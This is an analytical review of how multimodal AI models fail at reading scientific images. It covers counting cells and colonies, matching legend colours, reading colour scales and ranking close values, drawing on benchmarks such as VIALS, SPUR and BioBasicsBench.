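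A model that reliably solves only some tasks would still be useful if its confidence ratings identified them. Lau and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among the models that gave enough low ratings to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but still right at most 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash rated more than 96% of its answers 4 or 5, so its ratings were almost no help in identifying the right ones.

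"Never" here means never without tools. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% when it could write code to crop, measure and process the images, which means it already had the knowledge for many of the tasks it failed without tools.

### The seven types of failure

Lau and colleagues assigned one main cause to each task that a model got wrong at least once. The shares below are the lowest and highest among the ten models:

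| Type of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 28–42% | GPT-5.6 Sol finds five of the six cells that lie wholly inside the frame |
| Wrong value or feature | 13–26% | Four models call two blot lanes equal when one is 5% darker |
| Overlooked evidence | 12–21% | Most models report one tissue panel with blood vessels and miss a second |
| Misread representation | 14–22% | On a plasmid map, models pick a cutting site that lies inside the gene they need to keep whole |
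| Calculation | 4–11% | Claude Opus 5 gets a molecular mass wrong by one chemical group |
| Misapplied principle | 2–6% | Mistral Medium 3.5 takes a water-repelling contact for an electrostatic one |
| Invented finding | 0–4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro lists three real hydrogen bonds and three that don't exist |

Counting accounts for a third or more of the failures, although only a seventh of the tasks are about cell counting and quantification. This is possible because the category also includes counting bands on a gel, atoms in a molecule and contacts between a drug and a protein.

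The first four categories make up 83% to 93% of each model's failures. Lau and colleagues conclude that most errors arise while a model is reading or interpreting the image, before it calculates anything or applies a scientific principle. This is probably right as a rough description, but the method can't distinguish errors in perceiving the image from errors caused by missing knowledge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the sorting without seeing the images, working from the question, the correct answer and the failing model's written reasoning. It was instructed to look for a gap in scientific understanding, to avoid generic labels such as raw perception, and to define a counting error as not knowing which objects count under the rules of the experiment. In the example above, however, GPT-5.6 Sol applied the rule about edges correctly and simply missed a cell.

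The calculation example has the opposite problem. Claude Opus 5 did the arithmetic correctly but left out a methyl group, so the mass it calculated was 14.1 daltons too low. If the model overlooked the group in the drawing, this was a reading error classified as a calculation error. For a more trustworthy breakdown, experts would need to review the images and the models' reasoning together for at least a sample of the failures.

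### Reading across panels

VIALS mostly concerns images that scientists look at during an experiment. Published figures combine such images with charts, and readers have to connect the two. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images*, using SPUR, a set of 4,264 multiple-choice questions about 1,084 figures from life-science papers. The figures average 14.3 panels, compared with 1.9 in MicroVQA, because the team excluded any figure with six or fewer. The panels are charts, Western blots and four kinds of stained image.

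GPT-4o wrote the candidate questions from templates that specialists had designed. To remove questions that didn't require the image, the team had GPT-4o answer each one ten times from the text alone and dropped it if at least five answers were right. Experts then rejected 28.9% of the remaining questions, mostly for factual errors or a poor match with the intended task.

SPUR has three stages. Perception questions concern a single panel, cross-panel questions require comparisons between panels, and reasoning questions ask for a conclusion. The 20 models date from 2023 to December 2025, so they are older than the best models on VIALS. Six of them show the pattern:

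| Model | Perception | Cross-panel | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 51.8% | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 59.1% | 56.8% | 66.6% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 52.1% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 56.3% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 51.2% | 67.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 54.0% |

These scores look much better than those on VIALS, but the published examples offer five options, including "Cannot be determined", so guessing would score about 20% to 25%.

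Within the perception stage, Gemini 3 Pro did best on the shapes of cells and tissues (67.7%), followed by reading amounts (61.3%) and matching panels to experimental conditions (59.7%). Many of the weaker models had the most trouble with amounts. Matching is a small step, but an error there can undermine every later one. A model that mistakes treated cells for untreated ones can reach the wrong conclusion even if it reads the rest of the panel perfectly.

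In the cross-panel stage, the hardest questions asked about trends over a series of similar panels, such as cells stained after increasing doses of a drug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on these fell from 60.7% when the answer options involved one relation between panels to 34.0% when they involved four. This helps explain why the number of panels was a poor guide to difficulty in OmniVCBench, since a reader can ignore panels the question doesn't involve but has to get every comparison it does involve right.

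Models did better when the panels were of different kinds, such as a blot and a stained image. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because different experiments in one figure usually support the same conclusion, while a series of similar panels can show conflicting trends. If so, a model could do well on mixed panels by assuming they support the same conclusion.

The largest gap is within the reasoning scores. Gemini 3 Pro got 90.3% on questions about the direction of an effect, such as whether a protein promotes tumour growth, but 58.9% on questions about its size. A model that misreads more than a third of single panels can still often get the direction right, because a rise or fall is easier to see than an amount. It may also know from the literature which result to expect. Filtering out questions that GPT-4o could answer from the text alone would not have removed every question that a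 newer model could answer that way.

The type of study also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning accuracy was 47.3% on pathology and imaging studies, compared with 73.3% on animal experiments.

Ding and colleagues tried four methods of making models reason in explicit steps, and none helped consistently. When a small Qwen model was prompted to write down what it pictured at each step, its accuracy on reasoning questions was 98.6% if it had read the panels correctly and 9.3% if it had misread them, compared with 71.7% and 32.4% when it answered directly. The written steps seem to have made its conclusions depend more on how it read the panels, but its overall reasoning score barely changed (57.0% to 57.7%). A method that planned its steps without looking at the figure cut GLM-4.5V's overall score from 59.9% to 32.0%.

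### The missing expert scores

Lau and colleagues say that scientists in the relevant fields find the VIALS tasks straightforward. They had the data to calculate the experts' accuracy, because reviewers marked the experts' blind attempts while settling the reference answers. But the paper doesn't report how many of those attempts were right, or how many tasks the team discarded because experts couldn't agree. Expert accuracy before any discussion could have been 75% or 95%, and either figure would be consistent with the paper.

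The blot question asks for a ranking of eight lanes by the amount of one protein, with an equals sign for ties. The reference answer puts lane 3 above lane 1 because densitometry, which uses software to measure how dark the bands are, gives a 5% difference. Four of the ten models called the lanes equal. Many biologists looking at the blot would probably do the same, and few would base an argument on a 5% difference in a single blot. Lau and colleagues justify testing models without tools by saying that scientists can answer simply by viewing the image. That seems doubtful for this question.

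SPUR has a similar problem. Ding and colleagues conclude that models fall well short of experts, but they give no expert score, and some of the questions look debatable. One example shows stem cells from two strains of mice, stained with a dye that turns mineral deposits orange-red. The correct option is that, in both strains, the cells made to mature stain more strongly than the untreated ones. Another option compares the mature cells of one strain with the untreated cells of the other. According to the accompanying explanation, this option also appears to be true but is less directly supported, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong despite reading the image correctly.

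Questions like this might explain why Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, beat Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points on nearly 1,500 cross-panel questions in SPUR, and why even GPT-4o scored higher than Gemini. With that many questions, the 7-point gap is too large to be chance. The small model may really be better at these comparisons, but it seems more likely that the questions or reference answers penalise some kinds of careful reading. Without an expert score, we can't tell whether the ceiling on SPUR is nearer 95% or 75%.

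### Mistakes in routine laboratory work

OpenAI published BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments. A model receives gels, colony plates, microscope images or instrument readings and must interpret them, notice errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

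With a setting that allows extra reasoning, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on VIALS, which gives no partial credit. OpenAI describes the test as one for agents, so the models may have had software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is at least consistent with this, since it scored between 40% and 49% on VIALS when it had tools.

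A 23-point gain over the previous model is large, and it is consistent with the rise in Chartography scores over the same months. But OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make dependable judgements in a laboratory. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI sees room for improvement in interpreting images, checking controls and using the context of the experiment.

On one colony-counting task, GPT-6 Astra's total was about 12% too high. The model missed some colonies and counted some empty spots, so its errors partly cancelled out. For example, if a plate had 100 colonies and the model missed 8 but counted 20 empty spots, its total would be 112 despite 28 errors. A nearly correct total is therefore weak evidence that the model found the colonies.

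Whether an error of 12% matters depends on the purpose. Biologists often count colonies to estimate how many live bacteria a sample contained, and counts vary by about 12% by chance between plates that average 70 colonies. One error of that size would be tolerable, but a model that always counts too high would bias a whole experiment. The same errors are much worse when a biologist relies on the model to choose which colonies to pick, because they might try to pick one from an empty spot.

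Another of Astra's failures involved colony PCR, in which a biologist copies a stretch of DNA from several colonies and runs the copies on a gel to see which colonies carry the intended change. Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experimental identities and chose the wrong colony. Gemini 3 Pro had similar trouble matching panels to conditions on SPUR. A biologist who trusted Astra's answer might spend days growing the wrong bacteria before another test revealed the mistake.

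## Why do models miscount?

Some models miscount because they estimate a number instead of counting the objects one at a time. Others count one at a time but skip some objects, repeat some or misjudge which ones to include. The best models can now count dozens of separate dots without error, yet in photographs of 61 to 80 objects they are right only about a fifth of the time. Two studies from October 2026 explain the most about these errors, but they used dots, geometric shapes and everyday photographs. Tests on scientific figures mostly measure how often models miscount and provide much less evidence about the cause.

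### What exact counting requires

Suppose a biologist asks how many cells lie wholly inside the frame of a microscope image. To count them exactly, a model has to:

1. separate the cells, so that two touching ones don't pass for one;
2. apply the rule, which here excludes cells that the edge cuts off;
3. visit each remaining cell once;
4. keep a running total and report it.

Small cells make the first step harder, especially if the service has shrunk the image. Crowding mainly affects the third step, because a phrase like "the cell on the left" could then refer to several cells. Overlap can cause undercounting or overcounting, since two cells may look like one, or the visible parts of one cell may look like two.

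People can also estimate a quantity at a glance. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) explains that they recognise up to four objects quickly and almost without error, and that above four the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the number. With a spread of 15%, a standard figure for adults, estimates of 40 cells would typically be off by about 6. The size of the objects, their density and the area they cover also bias estimates. But crowding may harm estimating less than counting, because estimating doesn't depend on keeping one's place.

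In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that clustering made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite less accurate when it marked each dot with a numbered tag, but not when it simply gave a number. With tags, its accuracy fell from 90% on regular arrangements to 71% on clustered ones. Without tags, it rose from 51% to 67%.

### From four objects to 150

*Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025) concluded that current models "cannot count at all". The study showed seven models simple images of one to ten objects, such as apples or butterflies, on a white background. Qwen2.5-VL 72B did best with 89%, ahead of GPT-4V (74%) and Gemini Pro (60%). On a scale that psychologists use for young children, no model got beyond four. People can recognise four objects without counting, so reaching four does not show that a model can count.

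That probably underrates the best model. The images were spread evenly across counts from one to ten, so even if Qwen got every image of one to four objects right, it must have been right on about 82% of the images of five to ten objects. Someone estimating at a glance with a 15% spread would get only about 36% of those exactly right.

Testolin and colleagues also pointed out that the models they tested answered in a single step, whereas people count in sequence. Many newer models can reason before they answer. Jia and colleagues asked nine of them for just a number, at low reasoning effort where the model had such a setting. The second column below gives the largest number of dots up to which a model was exactly right at least 80% of the time. The others give the share of exact answers on each kind of image:

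| Model | Reliable up to | Dots (up to 60) | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 dots | 100% | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 dots | 96% | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 dots | 72% | 74.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 dots | 48% | 66.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 dots | 48% | 65.6% | 25% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 dots | 66% | 74.4% | 22% |

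The limits are rough because each rests on a few images per number. Grok's, for example, could be anywhere from 3 to 20.

Reasoning seems to account for part of the progress. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 on images of 150 dots, as expected if it were going through the dots in some way. GPT-5 mini's limit fell from 7 dots to 2 when reasoning was switched off. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered without hidden reasoning, so its scores may understate what it can do.

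However, a model that writes a long answer may still be estimating rather than counting. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to explain its steps on images of 80 or more dots, it counted the dots row by row in 6 of 30 replies, and all 6 totals were exact. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. Only 8 of those 24 totals were exact, and the 24 were too low by an average of 7.2 dots.

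### The reference gap

A model that does go through the objects needs a way to tell them apart. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini described shapes with phrases like "on the left side" and counted the same ellipse twice. When every shape had a printed number, it listed the ellipses by number and got the total right. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reference gap" for a model's failure to keep its words tied to particular objects or places as it reasons.

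Their counting test has 200 computer-drawn scenes, each with 5 to 47 outlined shapes (19 on average) arranged in rows and columns. The model must count the shapes in one class, such as parallelograms, and is told that squares and rectangles count as parallelograms too. The team drew each scene in four versions: plain, with a number above each shape, with the shapes shaded grey, and with faint grid lines. The shapes, question and answer stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the visual aid or from chance.

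Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on the full task than on two of its parts:

| Task for Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Count all the shapes, whatever their class | 96.5% |
| Say whether one cropped shape belongs to the class | 95.9% |
| Count the shapes in the class, plain image | 72.0% |
| Count the shapes in the class, numbered image | about 78% |

Missing or misreading individual shapes could in principle explain all of Claude's counting errors, although Chen and colleagues infer that most of the errors have another cause. If Claude misjudged each shape 4.1% of the time, independently of the others, it would judge all 19 correctly in only 45% of scenes, which is lower than the 72% it actually achieved.

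This estimate is probably too low. The cropped shape was a member of the class whenever the scene contained one, and a circle is presumably easier to rule out than a tilted parallelogram is to recognise. If Claude made mistakes only on shapes in the class, about three per scene, it would get roughly 87% of scenes right. The true figure is probably between 45% and 87%, which is consistent with a reference gap but doesn't prove that it is the main problem. Claude's near-perfect total for all shapes also suggests that it can keep track of which shapes it has counted, at least when they are in rows and it doesn't have to classify them.

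The visual aids provide better evidence, because a printed number doesn't make a parallelogram easier to recognise. Numbering raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average across five models. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about 6 points each, and GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL gained about 17 each. Shading added only 1.7 points on average and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so the gain from numbering didn't come simply from adding marks.

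How much a model gained seems to depend on whether it already had its own system for counting. On the plain images, Gemini assigned its own numbers to the shapes in 52% of its answers and scanned by row or column in another 31.5%. GPT-5.4 mini did one or the other in only 15.5%. Six Qwen3-VL models, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, all gained between 9 and 23.5 points from the numbers, so size alone didn't remove the need for them.

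Numbering removed about 6 of the 28 points Claude was losing, so a reference gap that numbers can close explains roughly a fifth of its errors. The rest may come from misjudging shapes, failing to count squares as parallelograms, or losing track despite the numbers.

It would be hard to prevent miscounts in a microscope image by printing a number beside each cell. Software has to find every cell before it can number them all, and by then the total is known. The numbers would be more useful for a question about one class of cells, such as how many are dividing.

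Models can also place the number tags themselves, but this helped much less. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, self-placed tags produced a clear gain for only one of nine models on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and for none on photographs of 8 to 80. Many models couldn't point accurately enough. When GPT-5 mini's tags hit an object, they typically landed about 4% of the image's width from the object's centre, compared with 0.16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

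### When the number itself goes wrong

A model may also separate the objects correctly but fail to name the total. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in images of Go boards and up to 99 characters in text. The text training covered the numbers above 49, but on boards with 50 or more stones the model's accuracy dropped from 100% to zero.

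The vision encoder's output still contained the information needed to count the stones. A simple classifier that checked this output for a stone at each position gave the right total for boards of up to 120 stones. When the team hid the signals for a few stones, the model's answer fell by exactly that many, so the model was using those signals to count. It miscounted because it hadn't learned to connect boards that full with the words for their totals.

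*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) similarly found that the correct count was readable from the internal states of ordinary models of up to 8 billion parameters, even when their answer was wrong. The test images were synthetic and showed one to nine objects.

We can't infer much about crowded scientific images from either result. Pang and colleagues made each stone exactly the size of one image patch and never let two overlap, which removes the difficulty of separating objects. Large commercial models were also presumably trained on many more numbers paired with images than this small model was.

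### Skipped and repeated objects

In crowded photographs, models skip objects far more often than they count them twice. Jia and colleagues compared each model's tags with the known positions of the objects. Per 100 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 28.7 and double-counted 1.8, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38.1 and double-counted 4.4. Both also tagged places with no object. Some of these errors come from the scoring method, because a tag near the end of a long object can register as both a skip and a tag on nothing.

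Skips and false tags can cancel out, as on OpenAI's colony-counting task. In a photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32. After tagging the logs, it correctly answered 46, but only 44 of its tags were on separate logs. One tag was a repeat, one was on nothing, and two logs had no tag.

A model that tags each object exactly once should get the same total in any order. Flash-Lite gave the same total on 65% of dot images when it tagged the dots twice in the same order, but on only 44% when it reversed the order the second time. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 87% and 86%.

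These problems may not be specific to counting. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that models struggle with many visual tasks that require processing items one at a time. It reports that models tend to fall furthest behind people on the tasks that take people longest.

### A crowded colony plate

Merged colonies and double counts can also cancel out. Suppose a plate has 84 colonies and a model counts them a quarter at a time. In the upper right, it counts two touching colonies as one. In the lower left, it includes a colony that sits just across the line in the lower right. It then counts that colony again in the lower right, which brings the total back to 84.

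| Quarter | True count | Model's count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 22 | 22 | none |
| Upper right | 19 | 18 | merged pair |
| Lower left | 25 | 26 | colony from the next quarter |
| Lower right | 18 | 18 | none, but one colony is a repeat |
| **Total** | **84** | **84** | |

The total is correct, but a biologist who picked the merged pair might unknowingly grow two different strains.

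The errors are also unlikely to keep cancelling. If colonies land at random, the number of touching pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of colonies, while the number of repeats along the dividing lines grows roughly in proportion to the number of colonies. A plate with three times as many colonies, 252, would have about nine touching pairs counted as single colonies and three colonies counted twice. The model's count would be 246, and the undercount would grow on more crowded plates.

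Software built for the task has similar trouble. *AgentCount* (Liu and Weber, 2026) counted colonies in 57 photographs of plates with a segmentation model, which outlines each object, rather than a multimodal model. Biologists usually rely on plates with between about 30 and 300 colonies. The software correctly placed 29 plates in this range, and its count was within 10% of the human count on 26 of them. But 10 other plates were too crowded to count, and the software placed 4 of them in the same range because it found no more than 300 colonies on each. The remaining errors were mostly on crowded plates with merged colonies or colonies at the edge.

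Merging is therefore partly caused by the image, and even a model that kept perfect track of its count would still face it. But merging can't explain GPT-6 Astra's overcount, which came from counting empty spots. The VIALS results don't settle why models miscount either, because their counting category included errors in deciding what to count.

### Counting on charts

Objects on a chart are usually fewer and better separated than colonies, and the best models count them fairly well. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, from August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% on counting questions about bar, line and pie charts from published papers. On the same questions, the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 65.2%, while Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4 Multimodal scored only about 15% and 13%.

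Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 46 counting questions, which would make the gap only six questions. The study shows that models miscount on real scientific charts, but it doesn't break the errors down into skips, repeats and misapplied rules, so it can't show whether a reference gap is responsible.

Palmeiro and colleagues tested models on synthetic scatterplots in July and August 2025. GPT-4.1 and at least one other model counted clusters well but located them poorly. No model located more than 25% of the clusters, whether it had to draw a box around each one or mark its centre.

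Strict scoring explains some of this. A cluster has no sharp centre, and the 10-pixel tolerance was tight for images about 600 pixels wide. Doubling the tolerance didn't change the overall pattern of results, but a looser standard for the boxes raised the share that OpenAI's o3 located to 50%.

Two other results don't depend on fuzzy cluster edges. On average, a model's count matched the number of boxes and centres it listed on only 61.4% of plots, so the count often didn't come from a stable list of clusters. Outliers are single points with exact positions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted them correctly on 90.5% of plots but located only 65% of them.

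No plot had more than six clusters, so a model could often have recognised the number without counting them one by one. Counting and locating clusters would probably be harder on a published scatterplot, where they overlap and experts may disagree about how many there are.

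## Why do colour and ranking questions go wrong?

Models mostly get colour questions wrong when they have to match a colour to something elsewhere in the figure, such as a legend entry or a number on a colour scale. Ranking questions mostly go wrong when two values are close, because a small misreading can reverse their order. Models rarely fail at the sorting itself. In an October 2026 study, one model almost always named the most common colours when given the correct counts as text, but was usually wrong when it answered from the image.

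### Three uses of colour

Take the plot of five treatments again, with a heat map beside it. A heat map is a grid in which each cell's colour stands for a value, such as how active a gene is in one tissue sample. A reader may have to:

1. name a colour, by saying that a curve is orange;
2. match a mark to the legend, by finding the entry with the same orange and reading the treatment's name;
3. read a value from a continuous scale, by finding where a cell's shade falls on the colour bar.

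These tasks need different amounts of precision. Many shades count as orange, and a legend offers only a handful of candidates, but a colour bar can contain hundreds of shades. The same flaw in an image can therefore be harmless for one task and serious for another:

| | Naming | Matching to a legend | Reading a colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hues | Matters only near a boundary, such as gold and yellow | Two entries become easy to confuse | Nearby values look the same |
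| Transparency | Red looks pink | Overlapping areas match no entry | The value shifts towards the pale end |
| Thin lines | Dark red looks pinker | Entries look more alike | A coloured contour line suggests a paler value |
| Small patches | Edges blend with the background | The legend's own sample may be tiny | Neighbouring cells merge into a value between them |

At Claude's standard image limit, the curves in the twelve-panel figure are only about 1.2 pixels wide. A curve that falls evenly across two pixels fills about 60% of each, and white fills the rest, so two such curves differ in colour only about 60% as much as they did in the original file.

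On a scale that runs evenly from white at 0 to dark blue at 100, a half-transparent cell with a value of 80 looks like 40. If shrinking merges a cell of 90 with a neighbour of 30, the result looks like 60. Both wrong values are plausible, so the reader wouldn't notice the error. The studies below didn't vary transparency or line width, so how much they hurt current models is still a guess.

### Naming colours

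In 2025, models could usually name a colour but did worse at comparing colours and much worse at counting how many an image contained. *COLORBENCH* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 32 models multiple-choice questions on ten colour tasks and tested whether recolouring an image changed their answers. InternVL2.5-26B, one of the better open models, scored 72.4% on recognising colours, 63.4% on comparing them and 22.6% on counting the different colours in an image. People did better than the models on every task that both took.

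Newer models compare colours fairly well. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (October 2026) showed eight models three colour patches and asked which of two pairs differed more. GPT-5.4 was right on 22 of 24 trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right on 21. Those are too few trials to show which of the three is best. The two differences were also always at least 4 units apart, on a scale where a difference of about 1 unit is just visible, so the study doesn't show how the models would do when the two differences are closer.

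The same models seemed much worse at naming colours. Yue and colleagues asked them to choose one of 11 basic names for each of eight patches. In neutral daylight, each model gave the expected name for only two or three patches. However, the expected names came from a formula that finds the nearest standard colour, and no people took the test. Nearly all the models got the yellow, purple and brown patches wrong, and since they were trained separately, these shared errors may come partly from the formula. The result is weak evidence that current models can't name colours, especially since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could still identify the colour of text after severe shrinking.

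A model can name a colour correctly and still get a comparison wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly named the tint on all 24 tinted colour charts, but when asked to pick the untinted chart from each pair, it was right only 16 times.

### Matching marks to the legend

The best evidence on legends comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LegendBench*, who generated 900 charts and then changed their legends in controlled ways. For each chart, they asked separate questions about reading the legend, finding the matching marks, reading a value and drawing a conclusion. The table gives September 2026 results for three of the models:

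| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the legend | 91.1% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Matching entries to marks | 84.4% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Reading values | 78.3% | 62.3% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning about the chart | 74.2% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Every question in a linked set | 52.4% | 29.2% | 31.0% |

Qwen loses 17 points between reading the legend and matching it to the marks, so it often reads correctly that orange means treatment B but attaches the name to the wrong curve. Gemini has more trouble with values. GPT-5.6 Sol is better at every step, but its small losses add up, so it gets everything right on only about half the sets. The charts don't seem to cause these errors, because Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy when they checked a sample of the questions.

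A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model used the legend. To test this, the team changed which label went with which marks without changing the data. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 31% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. Some of these changes gave the series similar colours, but the main results combine them with swapped labels, so they don't show the effect of similar colours alone.

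Colour still works better for models than most alternatives. When Qwen3.5-27B had to match legend entries to lines, it was right 86% of the time with colours, 80% with marker shapes and 76% with line styles such as dashes. For filled areas, it was right 80% of the time with colour, 50% with textures such as hatching and 72% with both, so an extra cue meant to help readers can make matching harder for a model. A black-and-white figure with five dashed curves would probably be more difficult than the coloured version.

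Charts with many colours seem to cause misread values. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) sorted 67 wrong answers from Claude and found that misread values made up a large share of its errors on stacked bars and pie charts. The paper suggests that the many colours make quantities harder to judge, but the shape of these charts could equally be responsible. A segment in the middle of a stacked bar doesn't start at zero, so the reader has to subtract one height from another to find its value.

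### Reading a colour scale

A continuous scale is the hardest of the three uses, and older models were very poor at reading it. *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) asked models for the value shown by a circle's shade and accepted answers within 5%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 were right on only 16% of 25 charts, compared with 54% and 48% when the value was shown by position on an axis.

This was worse than it sounds, because the values came from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so always answering 50 would have been right about 38% of the time. Yet both models found the darkest or lightest circle every time, so they could compare shades even though they couldn't turn a shade into a number.

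The closest 2026 test uses thermal images, in which colour stands for temperature and a colour bar gives the scale. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asked for the temperature at a marked point. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.9°C on average, and people by 2.7°C. InternVL 3 38B, an open model, was off by 3.6°C, although it read the numbers at both ends of the colour bar without error. It therefore had trouble placing a colour between the two ends. Surge AI found a similar problem on Chartography, where models assigned a location to the neighbouring contour band.

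When a model can't work out a value from a colour, it may give a familiar number instead. Two smaller models in the thermal test sometimes answered 37°C, normal body temperature, whatever the image showed. In the test by Yue and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 5,500 kelvin for all 27 images when asked to estimate the colour temperature of the light on a chart.

Gemini's encouraging result may not carry over to scientific heat maps. The thermal images show people, whose skin temperatures fall in a narrow and well-known range, so a model can make a good guess without reading the colour. It can't guess the values in a heat map of gene activity this way. Such a heat map can also have hundreds of small cells, which would blur together if the image were shrunk.

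### How small errors change a ranking

Suppose a model ranks treatments by reading each height and sorting the readings. The true heights of two treatments differ by d. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of readings fall within s of the true height.

The difference between the two readings is then centred on d. Its variance is s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The model reverses the two treatments whenever this difference falls below zero, which has the probability

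P(reversal) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The chance of a reversal falls quickly as the gap grows:

| True gap | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| half of s | 36% |
| equal to s | 24% |
| twice s | 8% |
| three times s | 1.7% |
| four times s | 0.2% |

In the plot of five treatments, the heights of the second and third treatments are 0.2 apart, and the next-smallest gap is 1.8. If s is 0.3, or 2.5% of the axis, the chance of reversing the second and third treatments is about 32%. The chance of reversing any other pair is about 1 in 90,000, so nearly all the ranking errors on this plot would come from that one near tie.

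Even if more careful reading halved the error to 0.15, a model would still have a 17% chance of reversing the pair. To get the order right 95% of the time, it would need an error of about 0.09, which is 4 pixels in the original file and less than 2 after the image is shrunk to Claude's standard limit.

Near ties also become more common as a figure shows more values. Suppose bars are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and s is 3. Five bars are 25 apart, so a model would almost never put them in the wrong order. Twenty bars are only about 5 apart, and the model would reverse about two neighbouring pairs on average. It could therefore read every bar quite well and still almost never rank all twenty correctly. A question about the tallest bar would be easier because it depends mainly on the gap between the top two.

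### Errors that cancel out

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so it often overstates the chance of a reversal. If a model misreads the axis and makes every value 10% too high, the order doesn't change. When two errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − r)). With a gap equal to s, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the chance of a reversal from 24% to 16%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 1%.

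GPT-4o and o1 read only 16% of the circles' shades to within 5%. If unbiased, independent errors explained this, their standard deviation, s, would have to be about 12. The two darkest of five circles typically differed by about 3, so the models would have confused them roughly 40% of the time. They never did, so they must have compared the shades directly or made much the same error on every circle.

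In the thermal test, Gemini 3 Pro read temperatures more accurately than people did, but it was worse at saying which of two people had, for example, the warmer forehead (74% against 84%). It was better than people at ordering one person's forehead, nose and chest by temperature (61% against 54%). People also did badly on this task, possibly because some of the temperatures were nearly equal, so a low ranking score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does worse than people.

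### Wrong labels and shortcuts

A model that misreads the legend can get a ranking wrong even when the heights are far apart. A wrong ranking of coloured curves can therefore come from the legend or from the heights, and the wrong answer itself can hint at which. When two heights are nearly tied, a model that errs usually names the treatment just above or below the right one, whereas after a legend error it can name any of them. If it says that the lowest of the five treatments ranks second, it probably matched the colour to the wrong name.

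Models can also copy the order of the legend instead of reading the chart. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B by rotating the legend entries and leaving the chart unchanged. The model ranked a series correctly 58% of the time when its legend position matched its true rank. When the two differed, the model gave the true rank only 30% of the time and the legend position 36% of the time.

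Many legends in published figures list treatments in the order of the experiment, such as control first and highest dose last, which may not match the order of the curves. Matching the two would help readers and probably this model too, but a scientist asking about someone else's figure can't rely on the legend being ordered that way.

### Coloured blocks and unused counts

The October 2026 study tested whether models use their own readings when they answer a ranking question. The images showed computer-drawn objects, each made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes and seen from two opposite sides. When asked how many cubes of each colour there were, people got every count right 93.3% of the time, and the best model 7.2% of the time. The human score is approximate because it comes from 30 volunteers who each answered one such question.

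The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 similar objects, which raised its score on this question from 3.0% to 68.6%. They also asked the trained model which colours were most common. Anyone with the right counts can answer this immediately, but the model usually got it wrong from the image:

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model, looking at the image | 35.0% |
| The researchers, working from the model's own counts | 74.6% |
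| The model, given its own counts as text | 74.2% |
| The model, given the true counts as text | 99.0% |

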